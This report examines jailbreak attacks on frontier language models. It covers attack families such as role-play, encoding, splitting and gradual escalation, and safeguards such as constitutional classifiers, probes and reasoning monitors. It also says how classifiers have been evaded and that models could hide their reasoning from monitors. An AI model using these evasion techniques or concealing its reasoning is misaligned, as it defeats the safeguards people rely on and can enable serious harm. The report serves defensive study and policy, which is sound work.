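# Jailbreak attacks on frontier AI models, and whether legal compliance and robust security can coexist

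## What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past an artificial intelligence (AI) model's safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant to block. The term comes from mobile phones, which owners "jailbreak" to remove the maker's restrictions, and some writers say "bypass" instead. Jailbreaks began as a curiosity of early public chatbots, but governments now worry about them. In June 2026, a US order that followed a report of one jailbreak led Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline for every user. Whether any developer can meet such demands depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak, and people define the term differently.

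### Models and their safeguards

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of a word. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program is good at predicting how passages from an enormous body of writing continue. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

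A model receives the developer's standing rules, the user's question and any web page it is reading as tokens in one context. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) points out that any of those tokens can in principle affect what the model does next. Most of the trouble with jailbreaks comes from this, since a user who can write to the model can also try to persuade it to break its rules.

A model trained on so much writing learns microbiology and software security along with cookery and history. Much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. Anthropic's July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards gives the example of scanning a codebase for flaws, which defenders do to repair their software and an attacker may do as the first step of a break-in. Developers therefore leave much dangerous knowledge in the model and train the model to withhold it. *AI Security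 Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, cites cases in which lone actors used models to plan shootings and bombings, and in which states used them for cyberattacks.

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to try to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Monitoring searches past use for signs of abuse, so the developer can shut down an attack that got through. Access controls limit who may use a model or its riskier abilities. Anthropic uses all four with Fable 5.

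### The definition

The most exact definition comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a "user-authored, inference-time prompt intended to circumvent safety constraints" and so to draw out behaviour that the model would otherwise withhold. "User-authored" means that the user writes the prompt, and "inference-time" means that the attack takes place while the finished model is answering, not during training. Because the attack has to be a prompt, the definition excludes stolen passwords and badly configured servers.

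This wording would cover a prompt that fails, and in ordinary speech nobody calls a failed attempt a jailbreak. Requiring success would exclude such prompts, but researchers have no standard definition of success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why attempts to reproduce published attacks sometimes did not match the published success rates. Some researchers count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt at the task or an answer that fulfils the harmful aim, so the same prompt can count as a jailbreak in one study but not in another.

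It is also unclear which safeguard a prompt has to defeat to count as a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis describe a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, while Anthropic also applies the word to techniques that get past the classifiers. This difference has already mattered in a public dispute. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, the company rejected one researcher's claim within days of the model's launch, saying the technique had not bypassed the classifiers. That alone does not settle the matter, because refusal training is also a safeguard. A prompt that defeats it is a jailbreak in the broad sense, even if it matters little as long as the classifiers still stop anything dangerous.

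### What a jailbreak is not

People most often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the trusted instructions of an application or a user. The attacker typically hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by the attacker's aim and position. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, who wants prohibited content, whereas in an indirect injection a third party plants the instructions and the user may well be the victim.

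Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Maple and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection, restricted to evading safety policy. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other, and their examples are fairly persuasive. Someone who makes a company's support bot recommend a competitor has injected an instruction, but has broken only the company's rules. Using role-play to coax dangerous content from a model with no application around it is a jailbreak, but it doesn't override anybody's instructions. On this view an attack can also be both, as when hidden text in a document leads a model to write a weapon recipe. Counting safety training as a kind of instruction could rescue the MLCommons view that all jailbreaks are prompt injections, though this stretches the word "instruction" a long way.

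System-prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions that an application's developer placed before the conversation. It may embarrass the developer, but the instructions are rarely dangerous in themselves. Damianakis and Psounis classify it as injection, the MLCommons benchmark leaves it out, and Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, does not try to prevent it.

An attacker can also get dangerous help by altering a model's weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can retrain it until it stops refusing, without a clever prompt. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the testing done at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported much less progress in protecting these models than in protecting models kept on developers' own servers. The distinction matters for any legal duty to repair, because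 a developer can patch a model it hosts but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Much misuse doesn't require getting past a safeguard. Anthropic allows Fable 5 to do some of the flaw-finding that other public models can already do, because defenders depend on it. An attacker who gets the same help has misused the model without jailbreaking it.

Capability tests run with the safeguards off also belong in a separate category. Testers run them to learn the most that a model could do. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. What Mythos 5 can do indicates what a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 might release, but not how hard that jailbreak would be to find.

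### Hazards and attacks

MLCommons distinguishes between *hazards* and *attacks*, which casual discussion of jailbreaks conflates. A hazard is the kind of harm sought, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the method used to get it, such as role-play or putting the request into code. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) made a similar distinction between a jailbreak's technique and its intent, and noted that either can vary while the other stays fixed. For example, the same role-play template can be used for requests about weapons or hate speech, and a request about weapons can be made through role-play or a cipher.

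The MLCommons benchmark is built on this separation. Maple and colleagues chose 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and gave them to each model first unaltered and then modified by various attacks. Since the requested harm stays the same, a change in the model's behaviour is evidence about the attack, apart from any errors by the automated judge that scores the answers.

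MLCommons uses a third term, risk, for the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. Calling something a jailbreak identifies it as an attack but doesn't specify which hazard the attack reached, let alone how great the risk is.

Attacks can also be static or dynamic. A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance. In a dynamic attack, the attacker repeatedly queries the target and revises the prompt based on its responses. Timm and colleagues still count an attack as static if an AI system rewords the request without seeing the target's response, or if the attacker writes a second message beforehand and sends it whatever the model replies. Dynamic attacks take much more effort than sending a fixed prompt, but they can succeed against well-defended models where static attacks fail.

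A prompt developed adaptively against one model can become a static attack on another. Some attacks in the MLCommons collection come from repeated queries to one model. Testers then send the finished prompts unchanged to other models, for which the attacks are static. A good score against static attacks therefore shows that a model resists existing prompts, but not how well it would resist a patient attacker targeting that model specifically.

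### Three test cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a foul-mouthed pirate, and the pirate tells a rude joke that the model would otherwise refuse to tell. By the MLCommons definition this is a jailbreak, because the user wrote a prompt to get round a restriction and it worked. It would not be one if the developer had never restricted rude jokes. The hazard is trivial either way. Davies separates one-off toxic replies from the jailbreaks his team looks for, and his figures suggest that regulators should do the same, because a rude joke is very weak evidence about whether the model would help someone with a pathogen. On a single model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the difference to where developers had concentrated their effort.

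In the second, harder case, a classifier blocks a programmer's request for help with a routine bug because it looks faintly like hacking, and the programmer disguises the request until it goes through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier is designed to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls getting past this safeguard a jailbreak, though a minor one. A benchmark that scores answers by the harm in them would record no success, because the answer harms nobody. If the original request had gone through undisguised, that would have been an ordinary classifier error, not a jailbreak.

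When a user such as the programmer bypasses a safeguard but gets only harmless output, the AI developer has complied with a rule against harmful output but broken a rule against any bypass. The second rule also gives developers a reason not to widen the safety margin. A wider margin makes dangerous answers harder to reach, but it also blocks more harmless output, so there are more harmless bypasses that would count as breaches. Anthropic, which has a stake in the classification, placed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor class.

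In the third case, someone asks a plain question about how to commit a crime, and the model answers it. This is not a jailbreak, because the user did nothing to get around a safeguard. It may well be the worse failure, since it takes no skill to exploit. It is also fairly common, at least among open-weight models. Across the eight that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of answers to plainly worded harmful requests were unsafe before any attack. That figure is rough, because the testers had kept only requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve trial systems, and their automated judge tended to flag safe answers as unsafe.

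Developers can use the classification to decide what to fix. A model that answers the plain question needs better basic refusals, while one that answers only the disguised version needs to get better at recognising disguised requests. If lawmakers used the same classification and forbade only jailbreaks, a developer could comply by releasing a model with no safeguards, because there would be nothing to bypass.

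### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that an attacker can reuse to get harmful and accurate information. The word "universal" is slightly misleading, since such a jailbreak need not work on every model or in every domain. Numerical thresholds determine how many requests it must unblock to qualify.

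Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many questions, and a jailbreak that works for one of them leaves the rest blocked. Each further attempt also gives the developer another chance to detect the misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a strategy along these lines for Fable 5, which is to keep non-universal jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very difficult to produce, and rely on monitoring to catch those that succeed.

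A narrow jailbreak can still be harmful. It could produce the pirate's joke, but it could also produce a working exploit for one piece of software. The reasoning about many steps is also weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, because a single answer can occasionally be enough. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks lets assessors raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable technique if, for instance, it has uncovered a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

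## Why jailbreaks work and what kinds there are

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Many later explanations of jailbreaks start from these two.

### The two proposed causes

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Refusing might then mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or breaking off a passage that was clearly heading towards an answer, and the model sometimes complies with the harmful request instead.

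Part of the conflict comes from the score that training maximises. For InstructGPT, whose training method GPT-4 inherited, OpenAI used a score with three parts. It rewarded answers that human raters preferred, penalised drift from the original text predictor, and rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The last two parts keep the model fluent, but they also preserve its tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Wei and colleagues argue that a bigger model trained on the same kind of score would have the same weakness.

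Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model understands forms of request that its refusal training didn't cover. The model learns to read a huge variety of languages, formats and codes from its original training text, but developers teach it to refuse using a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore answer a harmful request in an uncovered form as it would any other request.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including some controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took their 32 main harmful requests from the developers' safety testing, which should have favoured the models. Even so, for each request, at least one method worked on each model.

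Two of the researchers' comparisons bear on why jailbreaks work. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests when instructions ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal. The figure fell to zero when the researchers reversed those instructions, so the conflict between following instructions and refusing mattered, not just the extra text. They also put the requests into a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, while GPT-4 understood and complied with about a third. Because the more capable model was easier to attack in this way, the researchers doubted that scale alone would fix the problem. Their evidence was indirect, though, because the companies kept the models' weights and training data private.

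### What later research has found

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. The most direct evidence since then comes from researchers who studied the internal workings of open-weight models.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal states of three such models. An internal state is the long list of numbers that a model computes at each token. They averaged the states for harmful and harmless requests separately, then subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction" along which the two kinds of request differ. At the last token of the user's request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token before the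 answer began, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

To check whether harmfulness and refusal were separate, the team asked the models if harmless requests could cause harm, while pushing their internal states along one direction or the other. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. The team also found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which roughly fits the competing-objectives explanation.

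*HARC* (2026) reports that attacks differ in how they affect a model's internal harm and refusal signals. A well-known role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both, making the prompt resemble a harmless one internally, which looks more like mismatched generalisation. An attack in which another model rewords the request fits neither cause neatly, because it made the prompt register as harmless but raised the refusal signal. With the role-play and rewording attacks, both signals returned strongly after the model had started its answer, too late to redirect it.

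Zhao and colleagues used models with only seven or eight billion parameters, so their results may not hold for frontier models. There is a little evidence from larger models. When Timm and colleagues asked the frontier models in their tests to classify 360 harmful requests, the models labelled nearly all of them harmful. So the jailbreaks that later worked on some of these models did not depend on the models failing to identify the plain requests as harmful. The share labelled harmful may be slightly too high, because the testers counted a blocked rating as "harmful", and the test doesn't show how the models would classify the requests once they were disguised.

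The best behavioural evidence for mismatched generalisation is that combinations of techniques work better than the same techniques alone. In 2023, the strongest combination that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, while none of the techniques in it succeeded on more than about half alone. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found the same pattern in a small open-weight model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and a combination of three succeeded in five. The test was small, and adding the third technique gained nothing over the best pair, but their explanation is plausible. Developers can train a model against each known technique, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for the training examples to cover them.

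The two causes still explain fairly well, though not completely, why refusal training fails. They explain much less about a model with several other safeguards around it. For instance, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Timm and colleagues credit to more than a year of work on layered defences. That result is consistent with the 2023 prediction, since the developers added safeguards rather than relying on scale.

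### Attacks that change how a request looks

The earliest popular jailbreaks used false framing, especially role-play. The attacker places a harmful request inside a story, game or job where answering seems right. This exploits a model's training to follow instructions and stay in character, so it is mostly a case of competing objectives. Users shared these prompts on social media and dedicated websites, and developers trained their models to resist them. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that worked on GPT-4 for three quarters of the requests. But it also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

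In the 2026 MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and ready-made templates were still among the most effective attacks on eight open-weight models. Attacks that wrap a request in a structured format did about as well.

Disguise attacks change the form of a request but keep its meaning, for example by misspelling, rewording, translating or encoding it, or by turning it into an image. Maple and colleagues explain that small changes to the letters break up sensitive words, but the model can still reconstruct what the user wants. These attacks work because the model can interpret forms of the request that its safeguards don't cover.

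Disguising a request can also make an attack less effective, because the model has to decode it. In 2023 GPT-4 gave unclear answers to 62% of the requests in one simple cipher. FAR.AI used at most one disguise per attack because it found that combining several tends to make a prompt unreadable. As models improve, they learn to read more forms of text, and attackers may be able to use each new form as a disguise until developers extend the safeguards to it. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend filters that can decode the common disguises.

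False authority works because a model usually cannot check who is writing. An attacker may claim a profession that would justify the request, or cite a permission that doesn't exist. Developers can't train models to disregard all such claims, because doctors and security specialists ask about dangerous things in their work. One response is the instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to rank the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above those of third parties. Shida and colleagues point out that this design is meant for instructions that contradict each other. A false claim to be a toxicologist doesn't contradict any instruction, so the hierarchy doesn't address it.

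An attacker can also invent earlier exchanges in which the model seems to have answered similar requests. Language models pick up patterns from the text they are given, which is why ordinary users can show a model a few examples of what they want. The same ability makes a model that reads the invented exchanges more likely to comply with the next request. How easily an attacker can do this depends on whether they can edit the message history. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not, as in an ordinary chat window. FAR.AI's taxonomy includes the history among the parts of the input that an attack can manipulate, along with the system's standing instructions and the results of any tools.

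### Attacks that take many messages

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one in small steps. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described an attack of this type in 2024, and Shida and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 70% of the time. No single message looks dangerous, so a safeguard that checks messages one at a time is likely to miss the attack. The model's own earlier answers also help the attacker. The model tends to treat a request as legitimate because the conversation so far has been, a tendency Shida and colleagues call "contextual inertia".

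Timm and colleagues recommend filters that check the whole conversation. This should help, but developers still have to decide how far a conversation can drift before the filter intervenes, and a long discussion of infectious disease may drift far for innocent reasons. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single messages, so it doesn't measure attacks spread over several messages.

Splitting divides a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Within one message, an attacker can break up the sensitive phrases and have the model put them back together. An automated version worked on 59% of the requests to Claude v1.3, the model that had resisted all the role-play. The attacker can also spread the parts over separate conversations and assemble the answers without the model's help. This is much harder to stop, because only a safeguard that connects the conversations could find the pattern.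 If the developer would allow anyone to ask each question, this may even be misuse without a jailbreak.

Repeating a request takes no ingenuity, and it can work because models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Repetition alone is weak against current frontier models. In a test that made each of 360 undisguised requests ten times, Grok 4.5, the most compliant of the four models, answered 15 of the requests, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition is more useful when combined with other methods, because an attack that works only occasionally may be good enough for someone who can keep trying.

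In an automated search, a program, rather than a person, tries many prompts and refines the promising ones. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the internals of models they could fully access to find strings of text that made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on other models, though Shida and colleagues report that the latest models resist them better. Later programs need only a model's answers, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent the search.

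Automated search exploits whatever weaknesses remain after developers have dealt with the familiar attacks. Like other dynamic attacks, it is expensive to run, and Timm and colleagues left it out of their tests because it is practical for a handful of requests but not for a broad survey. According to Shida and colleagues, large experiments by the company Scale AI showed that human attackers could also still get past defences over several turns of conversation.

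### FAR.AI's building blocks

Most real attacks mix several of these methods, which makes them hard to classify. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism. This makes coverage easy to count but leaves out the other methods in a mixed attack. *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts techniques into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. MLCommons would not count data poisoning as a jailbreak, because it corrupts a model during training.

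FAR.AI instead classifies the parts of an attack. Its 2026 taxonomy lists 67 of these parts, which Timm and colleagues call primitives. They took most from published papers, public code and online communities, and developed a few themselves.

| Type of building block | Number | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can serve as an attack alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request, for example with a persona, a false authority or planted examples of compliance |
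| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | A fixed message that the attacker sends after the model's first answer |

An attack in this scheme has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹ selections, or about two million. Multiplying by 23 core strategies, 18 options for the transformation (including none) and seven for the follow-up gives about six billion combinations. Many of these don't make sense, but after excluding them, Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million.

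Many of the 100 million combinations are near-duplicates, because most of the total comes from switching augmentations on and off, so the count doesn't represent 100 million separate weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests, some building blocks raised the success rate across models and subjects, while others made almost no difference or even lowered it. A developer who counters one effective mechanism may therefore disable millions of combinations. The count also leaves out anything that isn't in the taxonomy, including all automated search against a live model.

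### Why blocking known prompts is not enough

A list of forbidden phrases would be the simplest defence, but it fails against nearly every family of attack because it only matches words, while the model responds to their meaning. A transformation or a rewording can remove every listed phrase and leave the request intact. Splitting and escalation may never need a listed phrase. MLCommons found while building its test attacks that each mechanism can take many surface forms even without any disguise, so adding known prompts to the list does little to stop new ones.

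Lengthening the list of blocked terms also does harm, because toxicologists, mining engineers and security staff use the same words for poisons, explosives and software flaws as attackers do. A list broad enough to catch most rewordings would block a lot of ordinary work and still miss encoded requests.

A classifier that assesses meaning has a better chance, because millions of different prompts may be attempts to get the same few things. Wei and colleagues argue that the safeguard must also be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, a condition they call safety-capability parity. If the model can read a form of text that the filter can't, an attacker can use that form to get past the filter. This makes it harder for developers to keep their filters small and cheap.

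The same difference between wording and mechanism explains why copied prompts tend to become less effective. Once a prompt circulates widely, developers can train against it or block it. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new wording. They did not publish a comparison of copies with rebuilt versions, but other evidence is consistent with their expectation. Maple and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to some older attacks, which would help explain the published success rates they could not reproduce. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) warns that even minor variations on a known strategy can easily defeat a model again.

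Mechanisms last longer because they depend on abilities that developers want to keep. A model that could not play a role, learn from examples, follow unusual formatting instructions or read many languages would be harder to jailbreak but much less useful. Developers have to teach the model, or a separate safeguard, to tell harmful uses of these abilities from ordinary ones, which takes longer than blocking a string of text.

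Some models may also learn from attacks to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, as Claude v1.3 did with harmless role-play. Maple and colleagues give this as one possible reason why three of the larger models in their benchmark produced fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Such a model would do well on tests that use familiar attacks, but it would frustrate people who write unusually and could still fail when an attack looks ordinary.

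Retesting the reported prompt is a poor way for an official to check whether a jailbreak has been fixed, because a developer can make that prompt fail within days without fixing the mechanism behind it. A better check would use new prompts that rely on the same mechanism, and harmless requests in the same style to see whether the developer has merely blocked the style.

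## The safeguards and what they cost users

Developers can't remove the causes of jailbreaks from a model without making it less useful, so they add other safeguards around it. In this approach, called defence in depth, every safeguard is imperfect, but an attacker has to get past several of them. The safeguards also block harmless requests, and catching more harmful ones usually means blocking more harmless ones.

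### One request through the layers

Someone who asks Claude Fable 5 to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it may be a tester hired by the software's owner or a thief. Both may word the request the same way.

The first layer is an access check, which vets the person rather than the request. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to customers it has vetted. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic cannot tell from an access check what a vetted customer will do later, or whether somebody has stolen the account. Fable is open to the public, so both malicious users and legitimate testers reach the next layer.

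An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It can stop requests that state a harmful aim and many that disguise one. It is weaker against splitting, where the attacker divides a request into pieces and the harmful meaning appears only after the model or the attacker combines them.

If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training. Refusal training costs almost nothing to run and covers every subject, but it fails in the ways described in the previous section. Customers can also easily undo it if the developer lets them retrain the model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo it.

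Developers can also monitor the model while it runs by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to estimate whether they match a pattern linked to harm. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed those states, and it can flag possible harm even when the text looks innocent. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new model, and it may miss examples unlike those it was trained on.

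Another kind of monitor reads the reasoning that many models write before answering. This may help with disguised requests, since the model may decode them in its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that hides what they are doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model they share among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

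An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Because it checks the answer, it can catch harmful content however the attacker disguised the request. Attackers respond by having the model disguise the answer too, and a classifier that checks only the answer may then miss the harmful content.

When a classifier stops a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. The tester in the example would therefore get a reply, but from a model without the abilities that made Fable attractive for the job.

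Finally, the developer can review past use. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of traffic for this purpose when it launched Fable 5. Review can reveal a task that an attacker has split across many requests. Human reviewers are better than software at ambiguous cases, but they are slow. Review also comes too late to withhold the answer, although the developer can still close the account and improve the classifiers.

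Some attacks pass every layer because no single request breaks a rule. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to make it reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. In ten of the eleven reported breaks, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic allows, such as repairs and explanations, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. The classifiers blocked requests that stated the aim. Anthropic expects weaker models could do as well without Fable's help, which would make these breaks fairly unimportant, but it reports no test of this.

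### Constitutional Classifiers

Fable's classifiers descend from a method that Anthropic researchers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow an explanation of school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes thousands of example requests and answers based on these rules. The developers then translate, reword and disguise the examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and use the results to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

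The researchers tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was not viable as a product.

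The team then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. Its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in an automated test from 86% to less than 5%. Running the model with them took 23.7% more computing power. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

These results describe different systems, though they are often cited together. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few extra refusals was tested only against automated attacks. When the team applied its improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

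The researchers also estimated how much each layer contributes by replaying a sample of the human attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. These figures probably understate the effect of refusal training, because the attackers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, leaving the model with less to refuse.

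A safeguard that sometimes fails can still offer protection when an attack takes many steps. Based on their most successful attacker, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The actual protection is weaker because someone who fails at one step can try again.

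### What came after

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless text. They could also get the answer past the output classifier by having the model use substitute terms that made sense only to someone who had read the request.

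The team's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Running it on everything took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so the researchers added a first check that uses less compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. By the team's estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

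The team offered rewards for attacks on each design. It counted an attack as a serious break if the model answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious breaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
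| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported. The evidence on robustness is thinner, because the last design had one break and the exchange classifier had two, which is a small difference to judge by. Together, the three newer designs had eight breaks in about 993,000 queries, less than half the original's rate, though the rewards and questions changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

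The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025. But the team's copy of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from retraining and different settings rather than the new architecture.

Anthropic now uses a similar arrangement against hacking. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block. OpenAI disclosed a comparable two-stage system in 2025, in which a fast first model checks only whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from their own system, whose first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, but the probe in Fable 5.1 sounds closer to OpenAI's topic filter.

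Other developers have disclosed parts of their defences. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers from Google and Meta that other companies can build into their products. It also describes a Microsoft service in which employees review flagged content when the automated result is uncertain.

### The safety margin and four kinds of hacking request

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. If the cut-off were the point where a request becomes more likely harmful than not, many harmful requests would score just below it and get through. Anthropic therefore widens the safety margin by setting the cut-off lower, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through.

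Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
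| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or malware | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The high-risk category includes the ordinary work of security professionals. A penetration test is legitimate if the system's owner has permitted it, but a classifier that reads text can't verify that permission. Some prohibited activities, such as evading defences, are also routine for defenders, but Anthropic prohibits them because it judges that they help attackers much more than defenders.

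The rule on finding flaws is also hard to apply. A request is high-risk only if other public models couldn't find the same flaw, but a request to check code looks the same whatever flaw the code contains. Which requests count as high-risk also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a distinction that is easier to see in the request. The model may search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

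Anthropic has narrowed the blocks in several steps since launch. The exception was a classifier it added after the US order, which flagged more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version produced 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than before. Part of the reduction came from allowing searches for flaws rather than from a more accurate classifier. In November, Help Net Security reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about a further 60% with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

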